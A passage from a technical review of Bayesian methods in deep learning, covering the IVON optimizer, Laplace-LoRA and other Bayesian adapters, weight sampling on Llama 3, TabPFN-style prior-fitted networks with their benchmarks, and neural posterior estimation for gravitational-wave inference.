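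The third step is easy to check with an example. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the slope of the loss is 1.3 at $m + 0.1$ and 0.7 at $m - 0.1$, the two curvature estimates are 1.3 × 0.1/0.01 = 13 and 0.7 × (−0.1)/0.01 = −7. Their average is 3, which equals the change in slope (0.6) divided by the distance between the points (0.2). Single estimates are very noisy, so $\beta_2$ has to be close to one. Shen and colleagues suggest values such as 0.99995, which averages over roughly 20,000 steps. Because estimates can be negative, the last term in the update for $h$ prevents $h + \delta$ from falling by more than half in one step, which keeps the variance positive.

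Adam also stores two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, so IVON needs about the same memory. Like Adam, IVON computes one gradient per step, and Shen and colleagues report nearly identical running times. Earlier variational methods needed more computation or failed to match ordinary training on large networks.

"Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks" compares IVON with AdamW by training GPT-2 models of three sizes on about 49 billion tokens of web text and measuring their perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Compared with AdamW, IVON lowered perplexity from 18.1 to 17.9 with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 with 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 with 773 million. In the largest model, this raised the typical probability of the correct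 token from 7.7% to 7.9%. The gain is small, and the comparison may slightly favor IVON, because its settings came from a search on a smaller model while AdamW's came from earlier work. Still, no variational method had previously matched AdamW at this size.

The ResNet-50 results on ImageNet make it possible to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of averaging. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older optimizer, often works better than AdamW on images.

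| Training and prediction method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.022 |

Most of the gain in accuracy appears even when the network uses only its mean weights. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with perturbed weights leads the network to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. But a network that uses only its mean weights is a point estimate, so it isn't Bayesian by Wilson's standard, which makes averaging the mark of a Bayesian method. Averaging improved calibration considerably, but took 64 forward passes per image. Similarly, for GPT-2, averaging lowered perplexity further only with more than eight samples.

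A single IVON posterior was less accurate on small photographs than an ensemble of five ordinary networks (92.7% against 93.6%), but it was better calibrated. IVON also works poorly with batch normalization, a standard component of image networks.

Later work has found more uses for IVON but has not pretrained larger models with it. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) again used the 125-million-weight GPT-2 and added a correction that reduces noise in the gradients. The extra computation improved perplexity, but no more than a batch three times as large would have. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The random weights help the model try more varied solutions, and lowering $\lambda$ increases the variety. This is a sensible use of a distribution over weights, but its purpose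 is exploration rather than an accurate estimate of uncertainty.

### Laplace-LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight of a language model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A $W_0$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so these two added matrices, called the adapter, together contain only 65,536 weights. Yang and colleagues' adapters for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, had about 6 million weights in total.

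Laplace-LoRA trains the adapter in the ordinary way and then fits a Gaussian around the result. Even for 6 million weights, a full covariance matrix would have 3.6 × 10¹³ entries, so the method uses the Kronecker-factored version. One of the two factors for each adapter matrix would still be as large as $W_0$, so the method compresses that factor too. To make a prediction, it treats the network as linear around its trained weights, which turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over the raw scores for the possible answers. It then draws scores from this second Gaussian, converts each draw into probabilities and averages them, without running the whole network again for each draw.

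Yang and colleagues tested this on six sets of commonsense and science questions with fixed answer choices. On the small version of Winogrande, where the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence, ordinary fine-tuning gave 67.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 31.2 percentage points. Laplace-LoRA reduced the error to 2.1 points with almost no change in accuracy, while an ensemble of three adapters reduced it only to 24.7. Fitting the Gaussian added 1–5% to the memory used in fine-tuning and about 10% to the time, even though they repeated the fit ten times per run.

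These are large improvements, but ordinary fine-tuning with no correction is an easy baseline to beat. Yang and colleagues also compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling. The table gives their calibration errors, in percentage points, when both methods could use data held back from training.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
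| Winogrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 18.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |

Temperature scaling achieves almost nine tenths of the average improvement by adjusting a single number. Laplace-LoRA can also set its prior from the training data alone, using MacKay's evidence method, which is an advantage when there are too few examples to hold any back.

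The results were weaker on unfamiliar subjects. When a model trained on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, answered questions on law, Laplace-LoRA reduced its calibration error from 35.2 to 24.7 points, but the model was still badly overconfident.

### Newer Bayesian adapters

Several later methods are designed to avoid the Laplace approximation's added complexity. *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for each weight in $A$ during fine-tuning and treats $B$ as known. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to a finished adapter, using the largest amount it can find that leaves performance on a chosen dataset nearly unchanged.

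IVON can also train adapters. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that IVON improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration error by 4.6% over AdamW on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. A follow-up, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025), compares several methods on the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, again using six sets of questions. It also removes the 10% of adapter weights with the highest uncertainty under IVON.

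| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 | −1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2 | −0.55 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1% | 10.9 | −0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | −0.52 |
| IVON, mean only | 80.8% | 13.3 | −0.80 |
| IVON, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | −0.65 |

IVON is more accurate than the other Bayesian methods, as Cong and colleagues say, but their description of its calibration as comparable is generous, since its calibration error with ten samples is almost twice BLoB's. IVON with its mean weights is the best choice for accuracy, while BLoB and Laplace-LoRA give better probabilities with slightly more wrong answers. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling.

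They also trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on grade-school mathematics and took a majority vote among 32 answers. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% when the answers came from different samples of the weights. Here too, most of the gain came from switching optimizers.

All of these methods leave $W_0$ fixed, so the posterior covers only what the model learned during fine-tuning. If a model wrongly learned during pretraining that only large mushrooms are poisonous, and the fine-tuning data contain no evidence about this, all ten sampled adapters will probably repeat the mistake.

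### Sampling on Llama 3

*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) reports the Llama 3 experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite as evidence for sampling. Duffield and colleagues put a posterior over the last attention layer, which has 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights. They trained ten copies of this layer on science textbooks with a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which adds a little random noise to each training step, and kept the last sample of each chain. Then they removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and had the model complete them, first in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks.

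With ten sets of weights, one can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, where entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual forecasts leaves the epistemic part:

$$\text{epistemic} = H\bigl[\text{average forecast}\bigr] - \text{average of } H\bigl[\text{each forecast}\bigr]$$

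For the small red mushroom, the averaged forecast of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, while the separate forecasts of 98% and 2% have 0.14 bits each. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.86 bits. In the second wood, both hypotheses give 50%, so the epistemic part is zero.

The table scores each measure by how often it ranks a Samoan statement as more uncertain than an English one.

| Model | Measure of uncertainty | Detection score | Loss on English |
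|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | Total | 0.62 | 4.68 |
| One fine-tuned network | Total | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled networks | Total | 0.90 | 4.40 |
| Ten sampled networks | Epistemic | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Two thirds of the improvement over the single network appears before anyone separates the two kinds of uncertainty. That part could come from having ten networks rather than from sampling, so an ordinary ensemble of ten would have been a fairer baseline. Duffield and colleagues point out that the added noise becomes very small with a lot of training data, so an ordinary ensemble is already close to their method. Ten samples from a single chain gave no better epistemic uncertainty, probably because the chain stayed near one solution. The test is also easy, since a simple language detector could tell Samoan from English. The experiment shows that stochastic-gradient sampling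 can run on part of a modern language model, but it is weak evidence that sampling is better than an ensemble.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on one book after another, using a Laplace approximation to the posterior from each book as the prior for the next. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting the earlier books, while the Bayesian version mostly kept what it had learned.

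### Rivals without a posterior

Most people who want a confidence estimate from a language model use simpler methods, such as asking the model to state its confidence in words, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are the same, the estimated confidence is 70%. Both work through an ordinary chat interface, without access to the weights. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) call such methods the most popular solutions and often effective, but object that they can't detect uncertainty about the weights themselves. A model that has learned only the size rule for mushrooms would call the small red one harmless nearly every time, so its answers would agree without being reliable.

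That objection would be stronger if posteriors over the weights clearly gave better results. Samplawski and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and related models that also accept images. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was very competitive with BLoB and the training-free method on every measure of uncertainty, at every size. Models with ordinary fine-tuning also became more accurate and better calibrated as they grew, so there was less for a Bayesian method to correct.

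They argue that earlier tests were poorly chosen. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, because the model could already answer most of the questions correctly. In that case, a Bayesian adapter amounts to a computationally heavy way of adjusting the model's confidence. On Winogrande, where fine-tuning helps more, Bayesian adapters gave better probabilities than point estimates with few training examples, but the methods' results converged as the training set grew.

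Bayesian adapters had their best results in active learning. An 8-billion-weight model had to match graphs to equations, starting with ten labeled examples and choosing ten more in each round. The Bayesian versions chose examples on which their sampled adapters disagreed, while the others chose those with the highest total uncertainty. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended up with better probabilities than the non-Bayesian ones. The best was ScalaBL, which learns only a handful of variances for each adapter and shares some authors with the benchmark. These results support the old argument that posteriors are most useful for deciding what to learn next.

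On medical images with added noise, models with Bayesian adapters were less confident in their wrong answers than models with ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling again did about as well, even though the noise made the images unlike the training data. It had failed badly on such data in the older experiments by Ovadia and colleagues.

The Bayesian methods also take more computation to run. Most of them needed ten forward passes for each answer, and Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew steeply with model size. The low overhead that Yang and colleagues reported was for fine-tuning, whereas Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction. Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

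Nearly all of these tests use multiple-choice questions, which suit Laplace-LoRA especially well. Its linear approximation requires calculating how each possible output depends on each adapter weight. With four answer choices and 6 million adapter weights, that is 24 million numbers. For free text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is 192 billion, or 27 times the number of weights in the model. Cong and colleagues note that this can be prohibitive.

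### Posteriors in frontier models

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have reported training or serving a frontier model with a posterior over its weights. One could have done so without reporting it, since leading developers publish little about their training methods. Outsiders could not tell if a developer had trained a model with IVON and served only the mean weights. Serving the posterior itself would be harder to overlook, because every answer would take extra computation.

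The published research is also far below that scale. The largest model that Shen and colleagues trained from scratch had 773 million weights, about a ninth as many as the small 7-billion-weight model. Above that size, the experiments described here put a posterior only on adapters or a single layer. Sommer and Rügamer advise their field to focus on models and adapters with up to tens of millions of weights, because only crude approximations are feasible for models with billions.

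This is partly because few university groups can afford to pretrain a large model with any optimizer. But IVON reportedly takes no more computation than AdamW and reaches a lower perplexity. If that held for large models, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about uncertainty. A public training run of a model with several billion weights would settle the question, but nobody seems to have announced one in the two years since the GPT-2 results.

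## How did prior-fitted networks come to beat strong baselines?

A prior-fitted network learns from simulated datasets to output the posterior predictive directly, without a posterior over its weights. Its best-known success is with tables, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and the task is to predict one column from the others. For about 20 years the best methods for such data were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and deep learning struggled to match them. Since 2022 a family of prior-fitted networks called TabPFN has overtaken boosted trees, at first only on very small tables.

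### The training objective

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The prior takes the form of a program that generates datasets. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, such as a rule that relates inputs to outputs.
2. Generate a dataset from that hypothesis and set aside one example, with input $x$ and label $y$.
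3. Give a transformer the other examples, $D$, and the input $x$, but hide the label. The transformer outputs a probability distribution $q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to reduce the log loss, $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$.

The network trains on millions of simulated datasets, and then its weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real dataset as $D$ and gets a forecast for a new $x$ in one forward pass. This is in-context learning, which means learning from examples in the input without changing the weights. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples.

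To see why the result is Bayesian, take all the rounds that happen to share the same $D$ and $x$. Different hypotheses can generate the same data, so the hidden label varies within this group. Each hypothesis turns up in the group in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is its posterior probability. The labels therefore occur with the frequencies of the posterior predictive, $p(y \mid x, D)$, and the expected loss is

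$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Bigl[-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\,\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\Bigr].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x, D)$ inside the sum splits this into two parts:

$$\ell(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,x}\bigl[H(p(\cdot \mid x, D))\bigr]}_{\text{constant}} + \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\bigr)\bigr].$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the prior, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior predictive, provided it is flexible enough to do so.

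This is easy to check with a coin. Suppose the program draws the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses it five times and hides the last toss. In a million rounds, about 200,000 have three heads in the first four tosses, and the fifth toss is also heads in about 133,000 of those. A perfect network therefore outputs 4/6, which is the standard Bayesian answer, (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). A network that output the usual point estimate of the bias, 3/4, would have an expected loss of 0.654 on these rounds, compared with 0.637 for 4/6. The difference of 0.017 is the divergence between the two forecasts.

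The guarantee applies on average over the prior. A dataset that the program almost never generates adds almost nothing to the loss, so the network can be badly wrong about it. Real networks also don't fully minimize the loss, partly because the same weights have to be used for every problem.

### From 30 examples to a million rows

Müller and colleagues began with Gaussian processes, whose predictions can be computed exactly. Their network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the correct ones. Next they used a Bayesian neural network as the prior, drawing random weights and computing labels for random inputs. The trained transformer learned to predict like a Bayesian neural network without computing a posterior over that network's weights. It matched the No-U-Turn Sampler's prediction quality in a ten-thousandth of the time, and variational inference's in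 a thousandth. However, the simulated networks were tiny, with two layers of at most 64 units, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training the transformer.

They also tested the methods on real tables, with only 30 labeled examples in each. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The prior-fitted network had the best average rank, 2.8, followed by the boosted-tree program XGBoost with 3.4. Its calibration error was 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost and 0.089 for a Bayesian neural network fitted by variational inference.

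Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) designed a more realistic prior for the first *TabPFN*. Half of its synthetic datasets came from random neural networks and the other half from structural causal models. For each causal model, the program draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and computes every node from its causes plus some noise. It then picks some nodes as the visible columns and one as the target, the column to predict. The visible columns may be causes of the target, effects of it, or connected to it only through hidden nodes. Graphs with few nodes are more probable, so the prior favors simple explanations.

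Training TabPFN took 20 hours on eight graphics cards and used about 9 million synthetic datasets. On 18 small real datasets, it clearly beat boosted trees and, in less than a second, matched automated systems that had an hour to try out and combine many models. But it accepted at most 1,000 training rows and 100 columns, and those 18 datasets contained only numbers, with no missing values.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) removed many of these limits in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in Nature. The new version handles up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, including data with categorical columns, missing values and outliers. Training took two weeks on eight graphics cards and used about 100 million synthetic datasets. The table compares it with CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree program in the test, on 29 classification and 28 regression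 datasets. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Method | Classification (ROC AUC) | Regression (typical error) |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, default settings | 0.752 | 0.872 |
| CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.822 | 0.875 |
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| TabPFN, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.952 | 0.968 |

With default settings, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and 4.8 seconds per regression dataset. It beat AutoGluon, an ensemble of many kinds of model, on classification. On regression, beating AutoGluon required a tuned ensemble of TabPFNs and at least five minutes. TabPFN loses its speed advantage when a user needs repeated predictions from one table. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, each new prediction took TabPFN 0.2 seconds and CatBoost 0.0002 seconds.

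Later versions grew quickly. The sizes below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026), technical reports by Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | July 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| Nature version | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 (50,000 at launch) | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
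| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 (2,000 with up to 100,000 rows) | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

A design change let TabPFN-3 scale to a million rows. The Nature version keeps a separate representation of every cell. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows, so the computation needed to compare them no longer depends on the number of columns.

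### Where trees and ordinary networks still win

Developers tend to pick tests that suit their own models, so shared benchmarks are better evidence. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 real tables for *TabArena*, a public benchmark they keep updated. On small data, prior-fitted networks and similar pretrained models roughly matched or beat boosted trees. By November 2025, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported first place on TabArena, ahead of tuned trees and level with a version of AutoGluon that takes four hours to tune and includes the previous TabPFN. In September 2026, the best variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods. It won 96% of its comparisons with the strongest conventional model, a tuned neural network called RealMLP, but only 57% of those with TabFM, Google's pretrained model for tables.

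TabArena consists of small and medium-sized tables whose test rows are a random sample of all the rows. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 harder datasets, some with up to a million training rows. In some datasets the test rows are later than the training rows, and in others they come from a group, such as a hospital or country, that is absent from the training data. On half of the datasets, at least one pretrained model was significantly better than all the conventional ones. On another 20%, a pretrained model matched the best conventional one. Conventional models clearly won on the remaining 42 datasets.

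The main causes of those 42 losses were having more than 100,000 training rows and having to predict for new groups. No other factor made a significant difference once the analysis accounted for size. Tuned trees and tuned neural networks won in both situations. TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the largest tables, although Prior Labs had reported a month earlier that it beat trees tuned for eight hours on tables with up to a million rows. Its advantage at that size evidently depends on the choice of tables.

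Prior Labs then changed the simulator to generate more grouped data, and TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on this benchmark. Tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still lead on large, grouped and time-ordered data. On grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles, but Prior Labs gave it the group labels for some rows, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes.

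None of this evidence is fully independent. Several of the people behind *Beyond IID* work at Prior Labs and others built competing models, so the losses they report are more convincing than the wins. An outside group, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), states its result in its paper's title, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

### Why the old costs did not apply

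A prior-fitted network avoids most of the computation that weight posteriors require, because its own weights are a point estimate. The hypotheses it averages over are the causal graphs and random networks in the simulator, which don't need to be stored after training. An ensemble needs a forward pass for each member, whereas a single pass through TabPFN approximates the average over all these hypotheses.

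Averaging can also improve accuracy on small tables, because a few hundred rows leave the posterior wide. Training a larger ordinary network can't make up for this shortage of data. Small tables are common. Hollmann and colleagues note in the Nature paper that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing them, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Prior-fitted networks use computing power, which is becoming more plentiful, to make better predictions from a fixed amount of real data.

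TabPFN won on measures that practitioners already cared about, so the field didn't need new benchmarks that reward uncertainty estimates. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) lists the measures that the TabArena benchmark uses for its 51 tasks. Thirty tasks use ROC AUC and 13 use the typical size of the error in numerical predictions, neither of which depends on calibration. The other eight use log loss, which does depend on it.

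TabPFN's probabilities are good too. Purucker and colleagues corrected every model's probabilities after training, and this helped most of them. Only TabPFN-2.6 and RealMLP got worse, which suggests that their probabilities needed little correction. These benchmarks compare complete methods, though, so we can't tell from them how much of TabPFN's advantage comes from averaging and how much from a well-designed prior.

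### Will such networks take over Bayesian prediction?

In *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) predict that prior-fitted networks "will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction" and create new ones. They cite one such network that forecast how a machine learning model would improve with further training, and did so over 10,000 times faster than earlier Bayesian methods. They also expect the computing power available for training to keep growing faster than the supply of real data. Several of them developed TabPFN, so their optimism is unsurprising. But one of them, David Rügamer, also co-wrote the 2026 argument for sampling network weights, so it is possible to see a future for both approaches.

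The method depends on having a good simulator. A prior-fitted network needs only a program that generates examples, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo needs formulas for the prior and the likelihood. TabPFN can therefore use a prior over causal graphs that a conventional sampler could not handle. But the program's output has to resemble real data, and Müller, Reuter and colleagues admit that it is often unclear which data a trained network will perform well on. Developers find out partly by trial and error, so the resulting prior is closer to a tuned component than to a statement of what anyone believed in advance. The 2021 experiments used six real datasets to adjust the prior, and Prior Labs revised its simulator to improve on the kinds of table where earlier versions were weak.

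The amount of data that fits in the input is another limit. A standard transformer compares each row with every other row, which means 100 million pairs for 10,000 rows and a trillion pairs for a million rows. The prior also matters less as data accumulate, so there may be less to gain on large tables even if the computation becomes practical. The method's strongest advocates, Müller, Reuter and colleagues, reply that ensembles still improve large image models, which suggests that posteriors remain fairly wide at that scale. But they concede that non-Bayesian methods will probably always be better suited to problems as large as language modeling.

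A prior-fitted network also doesn't show the hypotheses behind its forecast. For the small red mushroom, it would output 50% in both woods. Adding imaginary data reveals how the woods differ. Telling the network that one small red mushroom was poisonous would raise its next forecast to 96% in the first wood, where the rules disagree, but leave it at 50% in the second. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) explains a general version of this method, called the martingale posterior. The method draws a long run of imaginary data from the model's own forecasts, estimates the unknown quantity from that data, and repeats the process to see how much the estimates vary.

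### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

That procedure works only if the forecasts are consistent with one another. A Bayesian who expects heads with probability 4/6 after three heads in four tosses will move to 5/7 if the next toss is heads and to 4/7 if it is tails. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7} + \tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{4}{6}.$$

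Under the martingale property, updating a model on imaginary data sampled from its own forecasts shouldn't change those forecasts on average. Researchers can test this without knowing the model's prior. Müller, Reuter and colleagues ran a small test on a prior-fitted network, using 100 simulated datasets. The spread of the network's forecasts shrank slightly over the first few imaginary observations, which they count as a violation, and then stayed stable.

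They also found that the original design fails completely on one prior, the coin from the worked example. After one head, the right forecast is 2/3, and after 100 heads in a row it is 101/102. But a transformer combines its examples by taking weighted averages, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. The original network therefore can't distinguish one head from 100, or 3 heads in 4 tosses from 30 in 40, where the right forecasts are 67% and 74%. The derivation of the training objective is still correct, but it assumes a network that can represent the answer. The Nature version of TabPFN avoids the problem by adding random noise to the input so that no two rows look the same.

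TabPFN averages its forecasts over reordered copies of a table, which is another sign that the approximation is imperfect. The order of the columns carries no information, so an exact Bayesian forecast wouldn't depend on it. TabPFN-3.5 averages eight forecasts by default, each from a different rearrangement of the data, and the 2022 version could use 32.

Trained transformers can come very close to the exact Bayesian estimate in cases where it can be computed. *Universal priors* (2026) considers the problem of estimating many unknown quantities, drawn from an unknown distribution, from noisy measurements. The experiment allowed only two, five or ten possible distributions, few enough to compute the Bayesian estimate exactly. The difference between the transformer's estimates and the exact ones was small compared with the exact estimates' own error.

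Language models are a harder case because nobody chose their prior. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives the best-known argument that language models are Bayesian too. It assumes that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes all of its text. A model has to infer that concept to predict the next word well, and it can use the same ability to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. The paper proves that this happens for a simplified mathematical model of text. This shows how in-context learning could be Bayesian, but real documents are much messier.

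The direct tests have been less favorable. Falck and colleagues (2024) proposed the martingale property as a test of in-context learning and, according to Müller, Reuter and colleagues, found that language models don't satisfy it well. Training on text gives little reason to expect them to. The property assumes, for example, that the order of a list of coin tosses carries no information. But a list in a document may come from a textbook, a story or a person inventing a sequence that looks random, and then the order matters. A model could give the right probabilities for the next word of such a document and still violate the property. TabPFN's training data satisfy the assumption much better because its developers wrote the program that generates them.

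## Where has learned posterior inference become routine in science?

TabPFN's developers had to invent a program that generates plausible tables. Many scientists already have a program that generates plausible data, because their theories take the form of simulators. An epidemiologist can choose how contagious a disease is and simulate an outbreak, and a physicist can choose the masses of two black holes and compute the signal from their collision. Usually, though, they have the data and want to know which parameters produced them. Using the simulator to infer those parameters is called simulation-based inference.

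Bayes' rule requires the likelihood, which a simulator doesn't necessarily provide. An outbreak simulator, for example, randomly generates who meets whom and who falls ill. Computing the probability of the observed case counts would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of infections that could have led to them, and there are far too many.

### From approximate Bayesian computation to neural posterior estimation

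The older remedy is approximate Bayesian computation. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator, and keeps them only if the simulated data are close to the real data. The parameters that are kept are roughly a sample from the posterior.

This wastes most of the simulations. Suppose the epidemiologist compares ten weekly case counts, and a simulation has a one-in-ten chance of coming close to each. If the ten matches were independent, one simulation in ten billion would match all of them, so 1,000 samples would take ten trillion simulations. Accepting looser matches or comparing fewer numbers makes the method feasible but moves the result further from the true posterior.

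Neural posterior estimation learns from every simulation instead of discarding most of them. It trains like a prior-fitted network, with hidden parameters in place of a hidden label. The network receives the simulated data $d$, including any noise, and outputs a probability density $q_\phi(\theta \mid d)$ over the parameters $\theta$. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to reduce $-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid d)$. The network learns to approximate the posterior from simulations alone, so nobody needs to compute a likelihood.

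The network must be able to output complicated distributions, and a common choice is a normalizing flow. It draws a random number $u$ from a standard Gaussian and transforms it with an invertible function $f_d$ that depends on the data. With a single parameter and $f_d(u) = 30 + 2u$, the result is a Gaussian with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. Real flows use curved functions of many variables, which can produce skewed distributions or several peaks. The density of any sample is also easy to compute:

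$$q(\theta \mid d) = \pi\bigl(f_d^{-1}(\theta)\bigr)\,\bigl|\det J_{f_d^{-1}}\bigr|.$$

Here $\pi$ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space.

### DINGO and black holes

Gravitational-wave astronomy has a well-dated record of how learned posterior inference went from papers into use. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, and the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors pick them up when black holes or neutron stars merge. A merger of two black holes has 15 parameters, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky.

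Physicists can compute the likelihood here if they assume the detector noise is Gaussian, so ordinary samplers work. But drawing 10,000 independent samples typically requires simulating millions of signals, and a run takes between hours and months. Neural networks were attractive in this field mainly for their speed.

*Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2021) presented a system called DINGO. Detector noise changes over time, so an earlier network by some of the same researchers needed retraining for each event. DINGO takes a description of the current noise as an extra input, so one network can analyze many events. A second network, trained together with the flow, compresses tens of thousands of numbers from the detectors into 128 features.

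DINGO took about 20 seconds to analyze each of eight real mergers, compared with about a day for standard software. To measure agreement, Dax and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The average divergence between DINGO and the standard sampler was 0.0009, hardly more than the 0.0007 between two runs of the standard sampler with different random seeds. Switching to a different physical model of the signal produces a much larger divergence, around 0.02.

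Training one network took about ten days on a single graphics card, as long as ten conventional analyses. The team trained four networks to cover different observing periods, distances and numbers of detectors, so eight events alone would not have justified the effort. The number of events has since grown. *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts* (Marx, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detectors found three candidates in their first observing run and over 300 in total by the fourth.

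### Correcting the network's answer

A fast posterior is of limited use to a scientist who has to run the slow sampler to find out whether it is right. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, solved much of this problem by treating the network's samples as suggestions. Each sample $\theta_i$ receives a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{p(d \mid \theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i \mid d)},$$

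which is large where the network underestimated the posterior and small where it overestimated it. If the network is perfect, all the weights are equal. The effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Four samples with equal weights have an effective number of four. If one of them has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective number is only 169/103, or about 1.6. The sample efficiency is the effective number divided by the actual number. It is calculated for each event, and a low value is a warning about that event's result.

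The table shows the effect on two mergers. The middle columns give the average divergence from a standard sampler.

| Merger | Network alone | After correction | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW150914 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 28.8% |
| GW151012 | 0.0090 | 0.0007 | 12.5% |

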